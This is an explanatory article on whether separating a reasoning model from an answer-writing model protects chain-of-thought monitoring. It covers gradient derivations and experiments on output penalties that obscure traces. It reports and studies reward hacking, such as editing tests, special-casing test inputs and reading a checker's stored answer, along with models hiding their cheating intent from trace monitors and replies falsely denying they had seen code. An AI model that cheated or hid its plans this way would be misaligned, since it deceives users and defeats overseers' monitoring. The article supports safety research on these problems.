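# How training pressure still reaches the reasoning when one model reasons and another writes the answer

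## Why separate the model that reasons from the model that answers

The split between a reasoner and a presenter is a proposed safety design for AI systems built on large language models. One model, the reasoner, works through a request in writing. A second model, the presenter, reads some or all of that working and writes the reply that the user sees. Developers train models to give replies that are clear, polite and fit for the public, but they also want to read the working behind those replies so they can catch a model that is cheating on a task or deceiving its user. When one model produces both texts, training it to write presentable replies can make its working presentable too, which makes the working much less useful to anyone checking it. Proponents of the split hope to avoid this by training two models separately.

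### What a trace is and how reward shapes it

Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, leading developers have trained their models to write at length before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace for short. In a trace for a hard arithmetic problem, the model might set up an equation, make a mistake, start again and check the result against a simpler case. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the transformer, the network design used in nearly all leading models, can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something down. Any long enough series of steps in which each depends on the last must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory.

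Developers build this skill with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt consists of a trace followed by an answer. Each answer then gets a score, called the reward, which comes from running tests on the model's code, comparing the answer with a known solution, or having another language model grade it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make text from high-scoring attempts more probable and text from low-scoring attempts less probable. This adjustment covers the trace as well as the answer, even when the scorer had no access to the trace. For example, if double-checking the arithmetic in the trace leads to more correct answers, double-checking becomes more common.

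The reward often has two components, and the case for using separate models depends on distinguishing task reward from presentation reward. Task reward measures success at the job, such as whether the code passes its tests. Presentation reward measures how the answer looks to a user or grader, and it may be a penalty, such as a deduction for rudeness.

Korbak and colleagues liken a reasoning trace trained with answer-only rewards to a network's internal activations, because nobody supervises it directly and training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-scored answer. The trace can therefore contain things that the reward would punish in an answer, including a stated intent to misbehave. By contrast, when a user asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, its reasoning has been trained to look helpful and harmless, like everything else it writes.

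### Why developers read traces

Reward is an imperfect measure of what developers want. A coding model can raise its score by repairing a program, but also by editing the tests so that they always pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can be very hard to find in the finished work, especially in ten thousand lines of code. It is often easier to find in the reasoning trace, because models have frequently written out the plan in plain English before carrying it out.

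A monitor is a person or, more often, another language model that reads the trace and flags suspicious passages. Korbak and colleagues write that a developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one, or examine it in more depth. OpenAI uses trace monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes relying on it more heavily, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The safety case would show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot write a trace, and that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that the trace makes possible.

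All of this depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about outcome (did the model cheat on the coding task?), process (which steps did it take?) and influence (why did it give this answer?). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. A trace could leave out much of that reasoning and still contain the information a monitor needs.

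Developers also cannot assume that a model's reasoning will be monitorable. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitorability should be most dependable on hard tasks, where the model cannot succeed without writing its reasoning down, but Bürger and colleagues found failures there too. They gave models difficult medical diagnoses, with and without particular details about the patient, and looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. This shows that a trace can omit something that influenced the answer even when the model needs the trace to reach that answer. It does not show that a trace would also omit a plan to cheat, because diagnosis is only a harmless stand-in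 for misbehaviour.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this unevenness. Training shapes the trace to produce a well-scored output, while the monitor uses it to predict properties of that output. Ordinary training does not specifically reward keeping details that matter only to the monitor. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, a grader's rating of its traces for completeness and legibility on one set of questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 in 200 training steps, even though the length penalty had nothing to do with secrecy. On this view, monitorability is a by-product of how developers train models, and a change in the reward can reduce it.

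### What happened when OpenAI penalised the trace

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reports an attempt to stop a model from cheating by penalising it whenever a monitor detected a plan to cheat. The model, which was in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, worked on programming tasks while the monitor checked for reward hacking. It cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly than it did without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

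OpenAI describes this as the model having learned to hide its intent. The plan disappeared from the trace while the behaviour continued, which researchers call obfuscation. However, the monitor in the penalty experiment saw only the trace and never the model's actions, and OpenAI says the hidden hack in its published example was possible only for that reason. A monitor that also read the code might have noticed tests that could no longer fail. The experiment made the trace less reliable as evidence, and a developer would need that evidence most when the code is too long or too complicated to check.

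Anwar and colleagues produced the same problem on a small scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the tests it could see while evading a trace monitor, then chose a stage of training where the effect was strong. At that stage, 86.3% of the model's solutions were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. Because they chose the stage for its severity, the figures are better evidence of how far obfuscation can go than of how often it arises. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites other work with similar findings, including an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which adversarial optimisation degraded monitorability even after controlling for accuracy.

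OpenAI concluded that developers should not apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the traces of frontier reasoning models. Light pressure could improve both performance and behaviour in its experiments, but OpenAI still urged extreme caution because a developer would struggle to tell when the hiding had begun. This advice is now close to an industry position. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, asks developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". It allows exceptions if supervising the reasoning turns out to bring larger safety gains.

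Leaving reasoning traces alone creates a problem for companies that sell models, because a raw trace may contain material that breaks the company's own usage policies. OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or sanitise the trace before users see it. Vendors have partly adopted this approach. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys what outsiders can observe of commercial models, recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI showed summaries of the reasoning but withheld the traces. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also offered summaries, and omitted the reasoning by default for some models.

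When the public reads a summariser's output instead of the trace, developers have one less reason to clean up the trace. But the reasoning model still writes the answer, and developers still train it to give answers that please. Korbak and colleagues warn that this training alone may put pressure on the trace, because the same weights generate both the reasoning and the answer.

### Kokotajlo's proposal: Shoggoth and Face

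Between the release of o1 and OpenAI's March 2025 finding, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, proposed going a step further and having a second model write the answer. He called the reasoner the Shoggoth, after an internet joke that pictures a language model as one of H. P. Lovecraft's monsters behind a smiling mask, and the presenter the Face. The reasoner later also became known as the Mind, so the literature calls the design both Shoggoth/Face and Mind/Face. The fullest version of the proposal adds a paraphraser, which rewords the reasoning trace before the Face reads it.

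The researcher Abram Demski discussed the idea at length under the name abramdemski, in *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, and compared the trace in it to a canary in a coal mine. The developer does no alignment training on the trace, so that if deception develops there is some chance of seeing it there. In the case Kokotajlo had in mind, as Demski understood it, the reasoner plots openly and the presenter conceals. A monitor can then detect the mismatch between a frank trace and a misleading answer. (Demski liked this as an experiment and doubted it as a safety method for deployed systems.)

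Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a function that sorts invoices by date, so that the project's tests pass. The reasoner reads the request, the relevant files and any earlier conversation. In its trace, it examines the function, finds the date handling hard to fix, notes that the tests use only three invoices, and settles on a patch that returns those three in the right order without fixing the bug. The presenter reads the request and as much of the trace as the developer passes on, then writes a reply containing the patch and a short explanation. The user sees only the reply, while the monitor reads the trace and flags the shortcut.

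During training, the tests supply the task reward, say 1 point if they pass. A grader that reads only the reply supplies the presentation reward. It gives higher scores to clear and courteous explanations, but suppose it also deducts half a point for any reply that admits to a shortcut, as a badly designed grader might. The presenter trains on both rewards, since its whole job is to write a good reply. Over time it may well learn to leave the shortcut out of the explanation. This hurts the user, but the monitor can still find the plan in the trace, as long as the reasoner has not changed as well.

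Whether the reasoner changes depends on which rewards update it, and people who call it "unoptimised" can mean different things. One participant in Demski's discussion wanted to train only the Face and leave the other model alone. Another option is to train the reasoner on task reward and apply presentation reward only to the presenter. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, tested what it called a simplified version of Kokotajlo's proposal. In that version, two separate models were trained together on the output reward, including its penalty.

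| Reasoner | What updates it | What this promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | Nothing | No reward of either kind has shaped the trace | Habits from earlier training on text; weaker reasoning, since reinforcement learning is how developers improve it |
| Task reward only | Success at the task | No update rewards the reasoner for a better-looking answer | Any change in the trace that helps to raise the task score |
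| Full reward, own weights | Success at the task and the look of the answer | Updates to the presenter cannot alter the reasoner's weights | Presentation reward still updates the reasoner directly |

Suppose two attempts at the invoice example end in the same patch. In the frank attempt, the reasoning model writes in its trace that the patch works only for the test cases, and the presenter reads this and mentions it in the reply. The attempt earns 1 point for the task and loses half a point for the admission, for a total of 0.5. In the vague attempt, the reasoning model writes that the same patch handles the relevant cases, so the reply contains no admission and the attempt scores 1.

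If the reasoner isn't trained with reinforcement learning, the scores don't change it. If it is trained on the task reward alone, both attempts earn it 1 point, so training doesn't favour the vague trace over the frank one. If it is trained on the full reward, the vague trace scores half a point more, so training makes similar traces more likely. Giving the reasoner its own weights does not prevent this, because the penalty is part of the reasoner's own score. Demski made a related point about the original proposal, that training may still favour thoughts that help a deceptive Face even if nobody trains the trace to be deceptive.

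If a reasoner went through reinforcement learning earlier, those rewards still affect its traces, even if the developer freezes it while the presenter trains. Freezing alone is therefore not enough for the strongest guarantee in the table to hold.

Training pressure can still reach the reasoner in several ways. Reward on the final answer can reach it because the answer depends on the trace, as in the invoice example. Task reward can change the reasoning even when no one scores appearance. In a longer conversation, the reasoner reads the presenter's polished replies before writing its next trace. A reasoner trained alongside one presenter can learn to write whatever that presenter turns into high-scoring answers. Graders, human raters and the designers of later training runs may also use the trace, sometimes by mistake, as the safety group Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly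 accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

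## Where the training signal goes with one model and with two

Training pressure reaches a reasoner most directly through reward on the final answer. Developers of reasoning models typically update the weights with some version of a rule called the policy gradient. Its short derivation shows how the reward affects the reasoning and makes the benefits and limits of using two models much easier to see.

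### One model writes both texts

Call the prompt $x$, the trace $z$ and the answer $y$. A model with weights $\theta$ writes a particular trace with probability $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$, where the bar means "given". After that trace, it writes a particular answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$. The answer earns a reward $R(y)$, and the scorer never looks at the trace. The aim of training is to raise the average reward over everything the model might write:

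$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,R(y)$$

To do this, the developer needs the gradient of $J$, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. The weights appear in the probability of the trace and again in the probability of the answer, so the product rule of calculus gives a sum of two terms. Replacing each $\nabla\pi$ with the equal quantity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns that sum into an average over attempts, which the developer can estimate by sampling. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write the result in this form:

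$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts. Moving $\theta$ along the trace term, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$, makes this trace more probable. Moving it along the answer term, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$, makes this answer more probable after this trace. The reward multiplies both terms, so training reinforces the trace along with the answer.

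The same multiplier applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, for example, Yan and Hewitt (2026) sample eight attempts at the same prompt, score the answers, and subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference, called the advantage, multiplies each token's gradient. In one of their tasks, the reward depends only on how many words the answer contains, yet a token in the middle of the trace gets the same multiplier as the last word of the answer.

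In the previous section's invoice example, the frank attempt scored 0.5 and the vague one scored 1. The average is 0.75, so every token in the frank attempt gets a multiplier of −0.25 and every token in the vague attempt gets +0.25. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with the difference in score. Over many attempts, the pushes on phrases that are equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring traces roughly cancel. The admission that the patch works only for the test cases keeps appearing in the lower-scoring attempts, so training consistently pushes it down.

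Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) prove in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that subtracting any quantity the trace does not influence leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Because the traces' probabilities must sum to one, pushing every trace up by the same amount changes none of them. (Yan and Hewitt's average includes the attempt's own score, which shrinks the expected update by an eighth but keeps its direction.) So if the presentation reward penalizes answers by the same amount on average after every trace, the penalty exerts no pressure through the trace term, which depends only on differences between traces.

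The same trace can lead to different answers, so its score on any single attempt is partly luck. Averaged over many attempts, the score approaches the expected reward given that trace. Zhou and colleagues used this to build a training method for questions that have a reference answer. Their model writes only the trace. They then append the reference answer and reward the trace with the probability the model assigns to that answer. A trace that would lead the model to the right answer 70% of the time scores 0.7, whereas ordinary training would score it 1 on some attempts and 0 on others. When only one answer string counts as correct, their update has the same average as the ordinary one but less noise.

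### Two models divide the gradient between them

Now let a presenter with its own weights $\phi$ write the answer. The average reward depends on both sets of weights, and each model gets the gradient for its own:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The answer term has moved to the presenter. The trace term has stayed with the reasoner, and $R(y)$ still multiplies it. Averaging over the answers that the presenter might write gives each trace a score of its own, $Q_\phi(z)$, and the reasoner's gradient becomes

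$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[Q_\phi(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big],\qquad Q_\phi(z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(y)\big]$$

So the reasoner's training rates each trace by the average reward that the presenter earns from it. Separate weights do nothing to change that.

Researchers already train pairs of language models this way, for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does so to improve performance on mathematics and on judging other models' responses. One model writes a plan, and a second follows it to write the solution. In the main set-up, the two start as copies of the same model and are then trained separately. The planner's gradient has the form given above, with each plan weighted by the average reward of the solver's responses to it.

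Updating the reasoner also requires no access to the presenter's workings. Schulman and colleagues show that, in any chain of random choices leading to a cost, the update for one choice is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by the costs it influences. The calculation needs neither the derivatives nor the probabilities of the steps in between. The presenter could be a frozen model, a model rented from another company or a human copywriter, and reward on the finished answer would still put pressure on the reasoner.

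### Two mechanisms behind spillover

Spillover is a change in the trace caused by reward computed only on the answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two mechanisms for it, which correspond to the two terms of the single-model gradient.

Shared-weight spillover comes from the answer term. An update that makes presentable answers more probable changes the same weights that produce the traces, so the traces may become more presentable too. Tomek Korbak, in a comment on the note, described a very simple way this could happen. The last layer of a language model assigns a score to every word it could write next, and training might just lower the score of a penalised word everywhere. He added that this would not work for more complicated kinds of concealment, and he expected spillover to be weaker in larger models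 and in models with more training in reasoning.

Conditioning spillover comes from the trace term. Language models tend to repeat and build on what is already in their context, so a trace that mentions a shortcut makes an answer that mentions it more likely. A penalty on the answer then also counts against the trace, as in the invoice example. This could happen even in a model with completely separate habits for its traces and its answers, because the answer still depends on the trace.

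Giving the presenter its own weights removes shared-weight spillover, since the answer term no longer updates the reasoner, but it leaves conditioning spillover in place. When lukemarks and colleagues trained separate models, the traces kept the penalised content only some of the time, which they took as some evidence of conditioning spillover. They later regretted calling the two effects "parametric" and "conditional" spillover. The names suggest that an observer could tell them apart, but in both cases the observer sees only that something is missing from the trace.

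In the same comment, Korbak also suggested giving the trace and the answer separate vocabularies. That should stop an update from lowering one word's score in both places. But the answer would still depend on the trace, so conditioning spillover could continue.

The two roles can share one set of weights. In a longer version of their system, Wan and colleagues used a single model for both roles and changed only its instructions, because swapping models in and out of memory slowed down training. A reasoner and presenter built this way would have both kinds of spillover.

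### A worked example with a frank and a discreet trace

In this invented example, a reasoner can write only two traces. The frank trace includes a fact that the grader penalises if it appears in the answer, and the discreet trace omits it. The presenter completes the task equally often after either trace. Completing the task earns 1 point, and disclosing the fact in the answer loses 1 point.

| | After the frank trace | After the discreet trace |
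|---|---|---|
| Presenter completes the task | 90% | 90% |
| Presenter discloses the penalised fact | 60% | 10% |
| Average reward | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

A network settles on one option among several by giving each a number called a logit. Raising an option's logit raises its probability. Write $p$ for the probability of the frank trace, and hold the discreet trace's logit fixed. When the frank trace's logit rises slightly, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the two traces are equally likely. The average reward is $0.3p+0.8(1-p)$, so its gradient on the frank trace's logit is

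$$p(1-p)\,(0.3-0.8)=0.25\times(-0.5)=-0.125$$

The gradient is negative, so training makes the frank trace less likely, even though it is just as useful for the task and no scorer read it. One step of size 1 along this gradient reduces the frank trace's share of attempts from 50% to about 47%. If the presenter doesn't change, the share falls to 10% after about 26 such steps.

But the presenter is also being trained. The grader penalises disclosure after either trace, so the presenter's updates make it disclose less often in both cases. Suppose its disclosure rate eventually falls to 5% whichever trace it reads. Both traces then earn 0.85 on average, so the gradient on the frank trace's logit is $0.25\times 0 = 0$, even if the traces are still equally likely. The presenter now usually keeps the fact from the user, but the reasoner no longer gains anything by leaving it out of the trace.

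How much frankness survives depends on which model learns faster. The gap in average reward starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the presenter learns. Assume that it halves at a steady rate while the reasoner takes steps of size 1:

| Time for the presenter to halve the gap | Share of frank traces when the pressure has faded |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 44% |
| 5 steps | 29% |
| 20 steps | 9% |
| Never (the presenter is frozen) | Keeps falling towards zero |

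Once the gap has closed, the two traces receive the same reward, so nothing pushes the reasoner back towards frankness. It keeps the habits it learned under the earlier pressure. A developer who inspected the gradient late in training could therefore find no pressure on the trace and still have a reasoner that rarely writes frankly.

Assuming a steady rate of halving also somewhat overstates how fast the presenter learns. The presenter learns to handle frank traces only from attempts that contain one. By the time the reasoner's frank traces have fallen from 50% to 10% of attempts, the presenter sees a fifth as many per step, so it learns more slowly.

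This gives a developer some reason to train the presenter first, or faster. It also makes a frozen presenter a poor choice if the reasoner is training on the full reward, because the presenter keeps disclosing at the same rates and the gap never closes.

### The split reward

Replying to a comment on their note, lukemarks and colleagues described a more direct remedy. They proposed dropping the presentation reward, $R_{\text{pres}}$, from the reasoner's update and leaving the task reward, $R_{\text{task}}$, in place:

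$$\text{reasoner: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{presenter: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}(y)+R_{\text{pres}}(y))\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

With this split reward, the reasoner in the example now gets 0.9 for either trace, so the gradient on the frank trace's logit is $0.25\times(0.9-0.9)=0$. The gradient is zero from the first step, however fast the presenter learns.

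The remedy also needs separate weights. If a developer dropped the same term when training a single model, the trace term would no longer contain the presentation reward. The answer term would still carry that reward into the shared weights, so shared-weight spillover would remain. The two measures address different mechanisms, and lukemarks and colleagues proposed using them together.

Training two models on different rewards is not hard to arrange. Wan and colleagues did it in their main set-up. The solver earned 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the required format and −1 for a wrong one without it. The planner earned the average correctness of the solver's responses, and it also lost a point if its plan stated an explicit answer. (A penalty like that on a reasoner would be direct pressure on the trace, which a split is meant to avoid.)

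The harder requirement is that the developer can separate the two parts of the reward. Tests on a piece of code give a task score that doesn't depend on the reply's manners. A grader that gives a whole reply a single mark for quality doesn't separate the two, so any preference the grader has for discretion would reach the reasoner as task reward.

### Where the split reward stops working

Even a score based only on the task can discourage frank reasoning. The developer measures it on the presenter's answer, so the reasoner's score still depends on how well the presenter uses its trace. If the presenter handles frank traces badly, training will penalise the reasoner for frankness.

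Suppose that the presenter in the example completes the task after only 80% of frank traces, and still after 90% of discreet ones. In the invoice case, the presenter might react to a trace that calls the patch a shortcut by leaving the patch out of its reply, so that the tests fail. Under the split reward the gradient on the frank trace's logit is

$$0.25\times(0.8-0.9)=-0.025$$

Under the full reward it would be $0.25\times(0.2-0.8)=-0.15$, so the split reward has removed five-sixths of the pressure. The remaining sixth pushes in the same direction. A steady gap of 0.1 takes about five times as many steps as the original gap of 0.5 to push frank traces down to 10%, but a long training run can include that many.

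Presentation reward can cause this gap. It still trains the presenter, and a presenter that has learned to avoid certain subjects may write worse answers when the trace is full of those subjects. The presentation reward can therefore still affect the reasoner by changing how well the presenter writes answers, even though the developer has blocked that reward from the reasoner's update.

The gap could also go the other way, because a frank trace may give the presenter more information. If it raised success to 95%, the split reward would favour frankness, with a gradient of +0.0125. The equations don't determine which case is more common, and it could well differ between kinds of task.

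Training may also never reach the best combination of reasoner and presenter. A practised presenter might succeed with 95% of frank traces, while the current one manages only 80%. The reasoner then moves away from frankness before the presenter has had the practice. Researchers who study teams of learning agents call this relative over-generalisation. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a game in which two agents each pick A, B or C. They earn 3 if both pick A, but picking A alone brings a penalty of 6. Each agent starts by picking at random, so its partner picks A only a third of the time, and both learn to avoid the option that would serve them best together. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that the same problem can keep policy-gradient methods from finding better coordination in cooperative games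 with continuous actions. These results come from abstract games, not language models, so they don't show how often a reasoner and presenter would miss the best combination. But the reasoner's training has the feature that causes the problem, because it scores each trace by how well the current presenter uses it.

Wan and colleagues offer limited reassurance about training two models in turn. They argue that when both models share one reward and each update is suitably cautious, no update lowers the average reward, and training settles at a point where neither model can improve it alone. In the game above, the agents could settle on B or C and still fit that description. The argument also relies on the shared reward. Under a split reward, updates to the presenter may lower the success rate in return for better presentation, and the reasoner's traces will then shift in response to that drop.

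A developer could avoid the problem by having the reasoner finish with its own patch and running the tests on that before the presenter is involved. The presenter's failings would then not affect the reasoner's score. But the tests would be scoring something the reasoner wrote, so the developer would have to make sure they check only whether the patch works. The developer could also limit what the presenter reads, which changes what it can disclose or mishandle.

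### Freezing the reasoner

A reasoner that stays frozen for the whole run receives no gradient. Wan and colleagues instead trained their pair by alternately freezing one model and updating the other. A reasoner trained on that schedule gets no gradient during the presenter's turn, but during its own turn it gets the ordinary gradient, computed with the presenter from the previous round.

In the invented example, a frozen reasoner keeps writing the frank trace half the time. The average reward starts at 0.55, and the presenter alone can raise it to 0.9 by no longer disclosing the penalised fact. Training both models would not raise it further if the success rate stayed at 90%. The drawback of freezing the reasoner is that it will keep making any reasoning errors that cause the other 10% of attempts to fail, and the presenter may be unable to repair them.

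## What happened when a reasoner and a presenter were trained together

In July 2025, lukemarks and colleagues trained a small language model on puzzles, penalised certain content in its answers, and checked whether the same content disappeared from its reasoning traces. In some runs they used a separate reasoner and presenter instead of a single model. They did the work in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and presented it as early results they wanted feedback on. The same group published a follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, that November. This account is based only on the July note and the discussion of it.

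The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, which is much smaller than commercial systems. They used REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method, on text puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. In most experiments they added a penalty that depended only on the answer. One version deducted a fixed amount each time a chosen word appeared, up to a cap. If the deduction were 0.2 points per use and the cap were 1 point (invented figures), an answer would lose 0.2 points for using the word once and 1 point for using it five or more times. The other version used a second language model as a judge.

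### A single reply with a penalised word

In the simpler set-up, the model gets one puzzle and replies once. It reads descriptions of several objects, learns which ones set off a detector, and has to work out whether a new object would too. It reasons in a trace, then gives its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the reply.

The word also became rarer in the traces. In one run with the penalty it vanished from them entirely, while it stayed common in a run without the penalty. The researchers said they had cherry-picked that example, but the penalty also clearly lowered the count across many other runs.

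They then trained two copies of the model together, one writing the trace and the other the reply, on the whole reward, including the penalty. The word "detector" sometimes survived in the traces, but results varied widely between runs. They called this some positive evidence for the split, which seems about right. Losing the word matters little in itself, because a trace can explain which objects set off the device without calling it a detector.

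### A task that the model could pass only by cheating

In the second set-up, the model works over several turns in a computer terminal. It is given a grid of zeros and ones, has to find the size of the largest connected group of ones, and submits its number to a small program that checks it against a stored answer. It sees the result of each command and can try again. The researchers shifted the stored answer by a random amount, so the true solution always failed. Apart from making a lucky guess, the model could pass only by reading the stored answer in the program's code or by changing the program.

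In some runs, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the program's label for the stored answer. The phrase almost disappeared from the traces, but the model passed as often as before, so it was still looking up the answer. The researchers regard this as obfuscation because the model kept cheating while rarely using the phrase that had revealed it.

That is fair for a monitor that searches for the phrase. But when a reader asked what the traces looked like, the researchers replied that the model typically wrote "the answer" instead. In their example trace, the model still noted which number the checker expected. A person or a language model reading that trace would probably still become suspicious.

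With a separate reasoner and presenter, the phrase was more common in the traces than in those from the single-model runs with the penalty, but only in 5 of 10 runs.

### Using a judge instead of a banned phrase

To test whether the effect depended on penalising a fixed phrase, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini judge the replies. It read the model's explanations of what it was doing, with the commands removed, and scored whether they discussed reading the checker's code. Explanations that revealed more received a larger penalty. The judge never saw the reasoning traces during training, and the researchers scored those separately to measure the effect.

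As training went on, the traces and replies both revealed less. In early traces, the model openly mentioned that it had read the checker's code. In later ones, it just attempted the puzzle again and didn't mention the code. Many replies even stated that the model couldn't see the code, although it had read the code in the same turn. The researchers saw nothing like this in the runs without a penalty.

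In runs of 10,000 episodes (attempts at the task), the model passed 93.8% of the time without the penalty and 82.6% with it. Rohin Shah, a researcher who commented on the note, said the judge's penalty on the traces also fell, from roughly 0.32 to 0.13. One of the note's authors later reported a single run of 40,000 episodes, in which the penalty on the traces fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%.

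Honest work could not pass, so these pass rates also roughly measure cheating. In the shorter runs, cheating fell by about an eighth while the traces' score fell by more than half. In the long training run, the traces' score fell to about a sixth of Shah's starting figure, but the model still cheated in most episodes. These results are the note's best evidence of obfuscation because the traces changed far more than the behaviour did.

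All of these figures come from a single model writing both texts. The researchers also trained pairs with the judge's penalty and reported how much longer those runs took, but the note gives no results for the pairs' traces. Its only evidence for the split comes from penalising one word and one phrase.

### What partial protection suggests about the cause

Using separate weights for the reasoner and the presenter rules out shared-weight spillover. Where the word came back in the paired runs, shared weights were therefore probably part of the reason it had disappeared in the single-model runs. Where it still disappeared, conditioning spillover is the likely cause, because the reasoner was still training on the full reward.

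But other explanations are possible. A model's wording drifts during reinforcement learning even when nobody penalises it, and a word can disappear because shorter traces happen to do well on the task. In the terminal task, the reasoner also read the presenter's earlier replies, so once those replies had dropped "ground truth", the reasoner might have copied their wording without any change to its own weights.

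The runs where the word survived raise a similar doubt. A reasoner in a pair gets only the trace's part of the gradient, while a single model also gets the answer's part. The reasoner's weights may therefore change less over the same number of episodes, and it may keep an old word because it has learned less. Comparing how much each reasoner had improved at the task would help settle this.

The differences between runs are also consistent with the race between the two models described in the previous section, since the presenter may have learned to leave the word out earlier in some runs than in others. The researchers did not test this explanation, and ordinary randomness in training could produce the same differences.

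The judge experiment is harder to explain as drift in a single word, because the traces stopped mentioning an action that the model could have described in many ways. The experiment still doesn't identify the mechanism, because a single model wrote both texts and either kind of spillover could have been responsible.

### Objections and replies

Researchers discussed the experiments at length on the forum LessWrong, under the title *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. Tomek Korbak raised the objection most relevant to the split, that training may just make a penalised word less likely everywhere. The authors replied that they had tried a judge mainly because of this worry. They agreed it was a strong reason to be sceptical of the word results on their own, and said their future work would use only more complex penalties.

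This matters more for the split than for the note's main finding, which the judge experiment supports. If a word became less likely everywhere because the trace and the answer shared an output layer, separate weights would easily fix that. They might help much less when the penalty covers a whole subject, because a presenter that reads a frank trace can reveal the same thing in many ways.

Another commenter expected less spillover in models that separate their reasoning more clearly from their final response, and suspected that a model as small as Qwen3-4B barely separates the two. They suggested testing larger models, and also telling the model that it might lose points for admitting something in its answer but not for admitting it in its trace. The authors had tried only Qwen3-4B and said they would test others.

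Shah listed several features that made the set-up unusual. The cheat was easy and needed little or no reasoning, and because there was only one task, the model could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had rigged the task so that only cheating earned any reward, and had designed the penalty to encourage hiding. Since the judge read an explanation with the command removed, Shah considered the penalty about as close as one could get to penalising the reasoning without looking at it.

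He also doubted that the results were very alarming, because the pass rate had fallen by 11 percentage points. This could mean that rewards which encourage hiding make a model less competitive, or that the penalty had worked, at least partly, by reducing the bad behaviour.

The paper accepts the caveats and points to the 40,000-episode run, which recovered about two-fifths of the lost pass rate while the traces revealed even less. That weakens the first reading, because hiding may lower the pass rate less with more training. It also weakens the second, because the model cheated more often than in the shorter penalised runs. But this was a single run with no unpenalised run of the same length for comparison, and the paper is reluctant to infer much about competitiveness.

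Shah asked how hard the authors had worked to get the effect, since a long search would have been fairly good news for monitoring. They said it had been easy, and that the two penalised terms were the first they tried. Writing the judge's instructions took a few attempts, and the published results came from the first version whose penalty on the answers seemed to be settling down. Another reader spent two hours going through the judge's code with one of the authors and found no errors, though they didn't get through all of it.

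### Leaving something out is different from writing in code

One commenter asked readers to distinguish obfuscation from steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. A steganographic trace would still contain the reasoning about the cheat, but in a form only the model could use. The authors agreed with the distinction, and their experiments found no hidden codes. Instead, the model replaced a phrase with an everyday synonym or stopped mentioning what it had read.

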